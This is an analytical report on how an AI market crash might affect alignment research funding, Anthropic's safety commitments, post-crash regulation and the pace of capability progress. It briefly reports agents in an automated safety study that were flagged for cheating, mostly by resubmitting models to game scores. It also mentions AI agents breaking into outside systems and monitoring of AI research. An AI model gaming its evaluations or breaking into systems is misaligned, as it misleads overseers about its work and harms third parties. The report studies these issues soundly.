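Safety research may come to depend less on the number of researchers and more on compute. In most of their study, Chen and colleagues tested how much safety research AI agents can do on their own. They chose ten alignment failures, including flattering users, stating known falsehoods under pressure, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, they selected a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three to five public tests of the behaviour.

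Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or imitated a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 AI chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

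For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. If a model starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.9, the method has closed three quarters of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across all the tests. For two tests, this is the square root of the product of the two shares, so shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, although their ordinary average is 0.5. A method scored zero overall if there was even one test on which it didn't improve the model, which stopped the agents from perfecting one test and neglecting the rest.

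The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, their leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals. The agents' result was also partly luck, because it was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

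The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, on the early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and allowed Sonnet 5 to write only training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, so the two versions may differ in ways nobody measured.

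Work on the small models was cheap. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. Five agents would cost $960 for the full 48 hours. Testing 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 hours on one chip and costs $750 even at an assumed price of $10 an hour. An attempt on one failure would therefore cost less than $2,000, not counting scoring, monitoring and the salaries of the people who built the system. Anthropic has released the code, and a small non-profit could afford to use it even in a severe downturn if it could still buy access to a strong model.

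Studying harder problems would cost far more. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If one test occupies eight chips for two days, testing 150 methods would take 57,600 chip-hours, 768 times as many as before, and cost $576,000 at the same price. Few non-profits could pay that for each failure they studied. A frontier developer could, but in a shortage it would have to take the chips from paying customers or from training its next model.

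A downturn would not necessarily make compute scarce. If OpenAI could not pay for the computing it has ordered, the owners of the chips might rent them out cheaply, and safety groups that still had money would benefit. A shortage is more likely if lenders stop financing data centres while demand for AI continues to grow.

Capabilities research also uses a great deal of compute, so a shortage could slow it more than safety research. But Chen and colleagues expect agents to improve capabilities faster than alignment, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI doubling the pace of capabilities progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this on the future models it expected, not on current ones. If agents can speed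 up both kinds of research, a company short of chips and cash has a strong reason to assign them to capabilities research, which produces something to sell.

Cheap agents could also tempt managers to dismiss experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues' monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly resubmissions of the same model in search of a better score. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about mistakes that nobody catches, because automated research could look convincing but contain a systematic error that leads developers to believe wrongly that their next model is safe. They argue that much alignment research is hard to supervise because it has no clear measure of success. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had good tests, and somebody would have to write tests for new failures first.

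### Companies short of money

Safety work takes money and time, but the direct expense is small for a frontier developer. Anthropic plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year, on a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand independent testing of AI. Its stock market listing brought in at least 400 times that annual amount. It raised another $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

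Delaying a release for more testing can be expensive. If a developer has annualised revenue of $50 billion, as OpenAI does, and expects a new model to raise it by 10%, testing that model for six more weeks would cost about $580 million in sales. That is nearly three times what Anthropic plans to spend each year on the Accenture partnership. A developer that cannot afford the wait may release the model on schedule with some tests unfinished, even if it keeps all its safety researchers.

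Anthropic weakened its best-known safety commitment in February 2026, while money was plentiful. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. The company had committed to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that this commitment had always been conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

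Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no general commitment to pause. Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards and publishes regular risk reports, along with safety goals that it calls public but not binding. It promises to delay an extremely capable model in two situations. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic cannot yet match their precautions. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

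Anthropic mainly argued that if only careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace, and those that had paused would lose their ability to do safety research. It also had trouble telling when a model had crossed a danger level, saw little interest in regulation in Washington, and believed that some of the strongest safeguards were more than any single company could implement. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure alone oversimplifies the decision but is not wrong.

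The revision is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment during a boom. But Anthropic's revenue grew roughly 14-fold in the year to November 2026, so we can learn little from the revision about what companies do when money runs out. A downturn could even bring back the commitment to delay if it left Anthropic with a clear lead over its rivals. All of them would have to fall behind, however, including Google DeepMind, whose parent company is profitable.

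Anthropic also continued its safety work after the revision. One of its voluntary goals was to find ways around its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met that goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It is also delaying its next model and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Investors did not seem to object to the delay, since Anthropic's shares were up 8% at $99 when the news came out, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

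Investors may be less patient when a company is losing money. Legal experts told NPR that shareholders' demands could affect decisions such as whether to hold back a risky model. As a safeguard, Anthropic has a trust that can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how founders and employees might join forces against the trustees in a dispute over a couple of months of extra testing. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in Anthropic shares, and a steep fall in the share price would give them a strong personal reason to oppose a delay.

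A company with money can also afford to turn business away. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays Amodei's list of Anthropic's contributions to safety, which includes delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a dispute with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. A company that urgently needed revenue would find any of them harder to make.

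People who think safety work can survive a downturn reply that its direct cost is low enough for companies to keep funding it. Anthropic found that its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons had a reasonable cost, but it doubts that this will be true of stronger ones. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for its safety goals, which they consider relatively cheap. Anthropic's policy contains no such minimum. A minimum would make its safety teams more likely to survive a bad year, but managers could still give them less time to test each model. To protect that time as well, a company would need a testing period that managers could not shorten, or a regulator that could block a release.

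### Military and Chinese development

A crash in American markets would affect some developers more than others. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes one possible sequence in which American companies raise their prices, lay off skilled employees, and seek defence and national security contracts because government money is more reliable. They shift effort from chatbots to autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025.

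AI developed for the military would probably be harder for safety researchers to study, because outside groups cannot test a secret model and the people who can test it may not be free to publish their findings. But armies have good reasons to want reliable systems, and a defence contract could keep a developer's safety team employed after its commercial customers had gone.

Chatham House expects a crash to hurt China, but less than the United States. Chinese developers draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and they have favoured smaller, cheaper open models. If American companies narrowed their business to expensive products and government work, Chinese companies could win customers across much of the world.

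Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones, according to Mathur. If a downturn halved the speed of American development while Chinese developers continued as before, the Chinese developers would catch up in one to two years and then take the lead. The downturn could therefore delay the danger point by at most the original six to 12 months, however long it lasted. In the earlier example, a safety field of constant size that lost half its output for four years needed a two-year delay to make up for the loss.

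However, Chinese developers might not be able to continue as before, because they learn from American research and would also suffer from a worldwide recession. Chatham House calls its scenario only one hypothetical future, and it based its concern about a crash partly on the belief that large language models had plateaued, but models have improved considerably since then.

Greater use of Chinese models could also make some safety research easier. Chen and colleagues ran part of their study on Alibaba's Qwen models and GLM-4-32B, another Chinese model, because anyone can download and retrain them. Researchers who lost access to American companies could do the same, although they would still know little about how the developers trained those models.

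## Whether a crash would make AI regulation easier or harder

An AI company that is short of money may cut its safety testing, but it may also be less able to stop legislators from making testing compulsory. Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI companies, argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) that people who want limits on AI should prepare for a crash. He expects one to leave the companies' executives distracted and short of funds, while journalists criticize companies they used to admire and the public grows angry about wasted money and reckless harms. For a short time, legislators could then pass limits that the industry would block if it had more money.

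Many people in AI safety hope instead for a "warning shot", an accident that alarms the public without doing irreparable damage. Ellen thinks waiting for one is a bad plan because nobody knows when or how it will happen, and a model that can cause a convincing one is already close to having enormous effects. The industry could also still raise money afterwards by promising safer versions. He would rather restrict companies while they are weak than after they have built AI that acts on its own.

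Most of the rules he wants have little to do with superintelligence. They include limits on computing power, a ban on scraping data, worker protections, product liability, and approval before release, with independent auditors checking the safety tests. He concedes that rules aimed at AGI would be harder to pass after a crash, because the public would doubt that AGI was possible. He would rely on groups with their own grievances, such as artists, environmentalists and people who investigate deepfakes.

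Ellen considers AI safety organisations badly placed to lead such a campaign. They have mostly worked from inside, advising companies and governments, and he thinks this was failing before any crash, because OpenAI had closed its superalignment team and Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A crash would also expose people who talk about powerful AI to ridicule. Even with a new message, the organisations would lack the experienced mediators needed to unite groups that often oppose each other, and some of those groups distrust them for having worked with the companies. They also have no training in civil disobedience.

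He therefore wants donors to fund a movement outside AI safety before a crash, because coalitions take years to build. The money would go to existing groups of voice actors, technology workers, investigators and Christians, to groups worried about extinction, and to coaches who could train their organisers. He would prefer a crash confined to AI, because in a general recession organisers would struggle to raise money and working people would have less time to protest.

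His estimates of the chance of a crash have varied. In August 2024, in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, he gave at least an 80% chance that AI investment and share prices would fall sharply within five years and stay down for three months or more. He called this an AI winter, though this report uses the term for a much longer downturn. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he gave himself only about a 25% chance of winning, and his opponent put that chance at 4%. The bet and the forecast have different terms, so his two estimates are not directly comparable.

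Readers who replied to *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* mostly doubted that a crash would weaken AI companies enough to make regulation easier. One pointed out that developers can cut spending on training at short notice, while a glut of data centres would make their computing cheaper. Another expected Microsoft and Amazon to rescue OpenAI and Anthropic. A third thought that only investors would be outraged, and that investors were used to losing money on risky bets. Ellen agreed that computing would become cheaper and that a crash would not deter the companies without an organised movement.

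### The credibility of people who warned about powerful AI

Ellen expects sceptics to ridicule AI safety after a crash, and two writers friendlier to the field agree. Kelsey Piper discussed the problem in a Vox newsletter, *How AI's booms and busts are a distraction*, in August 2024, when investors were worrying about delayed models and slow sales. She thought many people predicting a bust misunderstood the technology, but she found it plausible that the next very expensive models would disappoint and that a quieter period would follow.

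Many of the people she knew who worried about AI safety hoped for a crash because it would give them time. But she thought much of the public understood "AI safety" as the claim that superintelligence would arrive within a few years. If it did not, she expected people to conclude that the safety work had been unnecessary. In her view, the case for that work rests on claims that do not depend on the date: machines can in principle reason as well as people, companies would profit enormously from building them, and nobody knows how to supervise them.

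In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that a crash could damage the credibility of experts on advanced AI. Most of them earned that credibility by correctly predicting that progress would be faster than others expected. To persuade policymakers, they stressed the most impressive test results and the largest investments, and after a crash policymakers could compare those claims with the fallen share prices. In his view, proposals about catastrophic risk would suffer especially, because they depend on a belief in rapid progress and lack secure support in either American party. The right objects to the regulation, while the left rejects the Silicon Valley premise behind it.

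Leicht also expects a crash to discredit policies that promote AI, such as faster permits for data centres. Environmentalists, unions and copyright holders who failed to stop those policies would then try again. Ellen predicts much the same coalition and wants to organise it, but Leicht fears that it would replace careful policy with a populist crackdown. They disagree, in effect, about whether rules written for other reasons would make AI safer. A moratorium on data centres, for example, could slow every American developer without requiring anyone to test a model. It would also reduce the computing available to safety researchers.

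Leicht advises people whose reputations rest on predictions of fast progress to keep quiet for a while after a crash. He thinks it is too late for them to hedge, because sceptics would quote any new caution as an admission. Explaining that they had predicted only a technical trend, not share prices, might be accurate but would remind everyone of what they used to say. He sees one possible benefit in that legislators might stop judging AI by its products and pay more attention to risks that customers never see, such as companies' internal use of unreleased models.

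### Share prices as evidence about risk

Piper advised policymakers to separate the question of whether investors' bets will pay off from the question of where AI is heading. Shares can fall because of interest rates, competition or too much debt. Leicht adds that investors can only buy shares in companies, not in the importance of AI itself, and that many of those bets conflict. If developers such as OpenAI keep most of the revenue, the firms that build products on their models will do badly, and vice versa. Some AI investments would therefore fail even if the technology transformed the economy.

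A crash can still be weak evidence that dangerous AI is further away. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance of dangerous AI within ten years. She also thinks a crash is somewhat less likely if such AI is coming, say 40% against 60%. These figures are only illustrative. After a crash, she should put the chance of dangerous AI at:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will soon become dangerous, and a crash lowers her estimate to 40%. A safety law worth passing at 50% would probably still be worth passing at 40%. If the crash had a cause unrelated to the technology, such as a rise in interest rates, it would not be evidence about the danger, and her estimate would stay at 50%. A crash that followed several disappointing generations of models would be stronger evidence that the danger is not close.

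Two falls in technology share prices in 2026 had little to do with how capable AI was. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Investors had also sold technology shares on 5 November, largely because they thought Congress might restrict AI. Treating that fall as proof that AI needs no restrictions would be circular.

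### Laws after three financial crashes

Ellen's argument depends on governments making rules after crashes, and American history offers some support for this. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the historian Margaret O'Mara points to the "regulatory guardrails" that Franklin Roosevelt's government created after the Great Crash. Congress also passed major laws after the dot-com crash and the financial crisis of 2008, but those laws took longer than the brief opening Ellen describes.

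| Crash | Law | Time from crash to law | Main harm the law addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | Securities Act, May 1933 | 3 years 7 months | Sellers of shares and bonds hid or invented information |
| October 1929 | Securities Exchange Act, June 1934 | 4 years 7 months | Manipulation on stock exchanges and excessive borrowing to buy shares |
| March 2000 (Nasdaq peak) | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | Nearly 2 years 5 months | False company accounts and compliant auditors |
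| September 2008 (Lehman Brothers fails) | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 1 year 10 months | Risky mortgages, hidden derivatives and banks too large to fail |

Falling prices alone did not produce the laws of the 1930s. Herbert Hoover remained president for more than three years after the crash, and Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 only after Roosevelt replaced him. By then a Senate inquiry, led in its best-known phase by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora, had shown the public specific culprits. It heard, for example, that National City Bank's securities business had sold Peruvian bonds to investors without passing on its own staff's warnings about Peru. The Securities Act addressed this harm directly by requiring sellers to disclose such information and making them liable for false statements.

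The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had even less to do with the fall in prices. The Nasdaq had been falling for 21 months when the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after investigators and journalists exposed its false accounts. The House then passed a fairly mild bill, which the White House preferred to the Senate's stricter one. On 25 June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted to misreporting $3.8 billion of expenses. Within three weeks the Senate passed its bill 97–0, and on 30 July President George W. Bush signed a law much like it. The law required chief executives to certify their accounts and created a board to supervise auditors. Most of the losses had come from investors overpaying for internet companies, and the law did nothing to stop that.

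After Lehman Brothers failed, Congress approved a $700 billion rescue in 18 days but took another 21 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act. The act addressed most of what had gone wrong, including derivatives and the failure of large banks, though it left the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac largely alone. It also created a consumer protection bureau, an idea that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had published in 2007, before the crisis peaked. The bureau's origin is good evidence for preparing proposals in advance, as Ellen recommends.

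It also suggests a problem with Leicht's advice to keep quiet. An expert who stayed silent for six months after a crash would still be in time for the vote, but might be too late to shape the proposal. The Treasury published its plan for financial reform only nine months after Lehman failed, and people who had said nothing until then would have had little influence on what it covered.

### Financial rules or safety rules

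All of these laws concerned finance, because the crashes had exposed financial wrongdoing and weakness. Congress did not use the dot-com crash to address the internet's other harms. In May 2000, two months after the Nasdaq peaked, the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a general law on online privacy. The commission's next chairman withdrew the request in October 2001, and Congress passed no such law in the years after the crash. A new administration and the attacks of 11 September 2001 also changed priorities, so the crash does not fully explain this outcome. But the industry's weakness was not enough to get a privacy law passed, even though a federal agency had proposed one.

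An AI crash would probably draw attention to debt and to deals in which companies finance their own customers. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* gives the example of Nvidia, which agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI planned to buy Nvidia's chips. According to the article, utilities have been building power plants and transmission lines for data centres, and if the data centres closed, some might ask regulators to let them recover the cost through all their customers' bills. Legislators would hear more from voters about electricity bills than about whether a model had deceived its testers.

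The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studies financial manias, expects the Federal Reserve to respond to a crash by putting huge amounts of cash into the financial system, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He thinks a bailout that mainly helped the rich would increase polarisation and might produce "true populist movements". Ellen hopes to organise similar anger, but people angry about a bailout may want to punish banks and billionaires without having a particular view on AI safety tests.

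*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a detailed plan for reform after a crash, has a similar emphasis. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, urges Congress to prepare now. He fears that lawmakers would otherwise rush to find an agenda and shelve broader reforms that take time to write, according to Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026). He also treats a crash as an opportunity for policy in Tech Policy Press' *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026). The Accelerator describes his proposals as ways to stabilise markets, protect workers and reform the industry. Industry reform could include safety testing, but catastrophic risk is not among the three stated aims.

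Other advocates of reform want to keep the two subjects separate. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, complains that policymakers in both parties, even those critical of AI, assume it will transform the world. A crash would strengthen his position and weaken that of anyone asking for rules on superintelligence.

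Financial rules can still help safety a little. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Now that Anthropic is listed, an employee who believed it was misleading investors about a dangerous model might have some protection under the act. Legislators could also copy the act by requiring chief executives to certify safety tests personally and outside auditors to check them. But someone would have to propose these requirements, because an inquiry into bad debts would not produce them by itself.

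### Congress since the share falls of 2026

Interest in AI rules was growing before the shares fell. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator set rules. In October, Democratic leaders of House committees asked five companies to report cases of their AI acting in ways its designers did not intend.

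Democrats then won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Two days later the Nasdaq fell by more than 5%. Nam's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* attributes the fall to investors' fear of new rules and of opposition to data centres. IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion Over Fears of Democrats' Promise* (2026) points out that nobody had introduced a new restriction that day. Older doubts about the returns on AI spending also played a part. Still, much of the fall happened because regulation already seemed likely, so the fall cannot have been what made it likely.

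The incidents that summer and autumn, when AI agents broke into outside systems, were closer to Ellen's warning shot than to a crash. They alarmed legislators while the companies still had plenty of money. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to elect more Republicans and failed. Campaigners for AI regulation may not need to wait until the industry is short of money.

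The losses soon became an argument against new rules. RedState's *Democrats Haven’t Taken Power Yet* (2026) blamed the party's AI plans for damaging Americans' retirement savings before any bill had come to a vote. President Trump regards AI as an engine of the stock market and has resisted anything that might hinder it, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Neither Ellen nor Leicht gives much weight to this response. Many Americans own AI shares through their pensions, so after a larger crash legislators might hesitate to pass anything that could lower the value of those pensions further.

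Democrats have not retreated from AI regulation so far. The day after the sell-off, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) listed the party's plans, including independent testing of advanced models, clearer liability for harm, and protection from higher electricity bills. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, named electricity costs among his priorities. Representative Lori Trahan is working on the safety tests. Lau and colleagues report that she is also rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

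In November, House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose more than two dozen members plan to investigate AI failures and advise Congress on them. On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech and answered critics who call him and the experts he cites alarmists, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier.

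The loss of credibility that Piper and Leicht predicted has therefore not yet happened in Congress. The fall in prices may have been too small and too recent to cause it. Prices also fell while AI was visibly becoming more capable and more dangerous, whereas Piper had in mind a bust that began with disappointing models. If the next few generations of models disappoint, or if the attacks stop, legislators may find the warnings easier to dismiss.

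Trump could veto any AI regulation that Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the brokerage Raymond James, thinks a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Otherwise, he thinks, Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year.

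## Whether less money would slow AI progress, and for how long

A downturn can delay dangerous AI only if reduced funding slows capabilities research. Funding leads to new capabilities through several steps, and some of them would continue for years after investors left.

### From money to capability

Developers spend most of their money on chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity that runs them. Some of this compute serves customers and some trains new models. Much of the rest goes to small-scale experiments that test ideas, such as a new way of selecting training data. Successful experiments produce better algorithms, which can train a stronger model on the same number of chips. The stronger model attracts customers and investors, who pay for more chips.

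In a downturn, a developer first cuts what it has not yet paid for. Within weeks, it can stop renting chips, freeze hiring and postpone its next large training run, and lenders can refuse to finance a data centre that nobody has started to build. Chips already installed stay in use much longer. Their owners have paid most of the cost in advance, so an owner in trouble will usually keep running them or sell them to someone who will. Published methods stay public, and trained models still work. Experienced researchers who are laid off keep their skills, although their team's shared knowledge may be lost.

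Rebuilding takes longer the further back in the supply chain the damage goes. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates lead times for investments of different sizes.

| What a developer needs | Investment | Time before it can use the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
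| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new factory for the most advanced chips | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These lead times also delay the effect of a downturn, because builders will probably finish many of the data centres they have begun. Even if spending froze, the world's total compute would keep growing. The world's new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. If it had always grown at that rate, 60% of installed capacity would be less than a year old.

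Suppose chip owners keep adding capacity at today's rate but stop increasing that rate. Because total capacity now grows 2.5-fold a year, they would add ln 2.5, or about 0.92, of today's total each year, and capacity would almost double in the first year. After three years it would be 3.7 times today's level, compared with 15.6 times if the boom had continued. If owners added only half as much as they do today, capacity would still reach 2.4 times today's level in three years. These figures ignore chips that wear out, but they show why a downturn would have to be deep to stop compute from growing.

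### Models of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

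Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be almost any smooth function. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve when researchers use an amount E of compute for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much more researchers discover when they have more compute. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, so developers have to keep adding compute to improve efficiency at a steady rate.

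Historically, both the time horizon and the compute used for research have grown at roughly constant rates. Combined with the two equations, this implies a simple rule:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Slower compute growth slows progress in two ways: developers have less compute for training, and their experiments improve algorithms more slowly.

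Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing them separates the effect of compute from that of algorithms. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family, and about 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and training data. The slope was about 0.45, meaning that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon nearly three times as long. They do not consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

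They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending plans, as reported in September 2025. Under those plans, OpenAI's compute would grow at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. As a result, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

The delays are this long because the forecast assumes that compute keeps growing at the lower rate indefinitely after 2030, so AI falls further behind its old trend every year, and the hardest milestones are delayed most. But downturns eventually end. If one halved the growth of compute for four years, the rule implies a two-year delay for week-long and month-long tasks alike, as long as developers reached those milestones after the downturn.

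The rule would overstate the delay if researchers' work mattered much more than compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with a version of the model in which staff numbers also contribute to algorithmic progress. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while the growth of its compute halved, the time horizon would grow about 45% more slowly, rather than the 50% given by the rule. In a downturn, staff numbers would probably stop growing too, which would bring the slowdown closer to the rule's figure.

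METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", partly because developers invest more in algorithms instead. This shift is plausible when developers have money but cannot get enough chips or power. In a downturn, they would be short of money for both compute and work on algorithms.

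Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute. If AI agents became good enough to improve algorithms on a fixed number of chips, progress could continue or even accelerate through a downturn. But agents and the experiments they run both need compute. One forecaster, using a model in which AI does a growing share of the research, estimated that cutting a company's research compute by 90% would make progress about six times slower than holding that compute constant, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

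### How fast algorithms improve

Progress could continue on existing chips mainly because algorithms are improving. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, so a developer could match this year's model next year with less than a third of the compute. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 37 times a year. The central estimate is close to that of an earlier Epoch study, in which Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling halved about every eight months. Their interval was five to 14 months, equivalent to an annual gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Some forecasters now assume an annual gain of about 10 times.

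The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that it is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. This is weaker evidence about algorithms, since prices also depend on chips and competition, but it means a developer with a frozen budget could do more each year.

These estimates come from a period in which compute was growing rapidly, and nobody knows how much of the improvement depended on that growth. In Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, most of it did. Suppose that algorithms have been improving 3.5-fold a year, that β is 1, and that compute for experiments then stays constant. After t years, efficiency has grown by a factor of:

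1 + (ln 3.5 × t)

After three years that is a factor of about 4.8, compared with about 43 at the old rate. Measured in doublings, researchers have made about 40% of their usual progress. Progress is fastest in the first year, when easy ideas remain, and slows after that.

A single good idea can also matter more than the average rate suggests. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers also spent heavily on training them, so the idea does not explain all of the faster progress, but a small group could come up with a similar idea during a downturn.

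### What an overhang would do after a downturn

When the money returns, developers might make up lost time by using the cheaper chips and untried ideas that had built up in the meantime. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, used this possibility to argue against a deliberate pause. Most proposals for a pause would not stop work on chips, which have many uses besides AI. Belrose expected the computing power that a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had from 2006 to 2021, so AI systems would run at least 16 times as fast after a ten-year pause. If governments lifted the pause all at once, capabilities might jump.

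Belrose thought the danger of the jump outweighed the benefit of the extra time. When progress is gradual, researchers can find faults in one model and use what they learn on the next, which is only slightly stronger. After a jump, they would have to get a much stronger system right with little practice. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubted governments would manage this well. Even with a gradual lifting, developers would gain access to better hardware faster than without a pause.

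A frozen budget works differently from a ban. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training this year and would normally double that every year, while chips improve at Belrose's rate. A downturn holds the budget at $1 billion for the next three years. In the fourth year, either the budget starts doubling again from $1 billion, or investors restore it to the $16 billion it would otherwise have reached. The table shows how much training compute the developer can buy, as a multiple of this year's amount.

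| Year | No downturn | Budget starts doubling again | Budget returns to its old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
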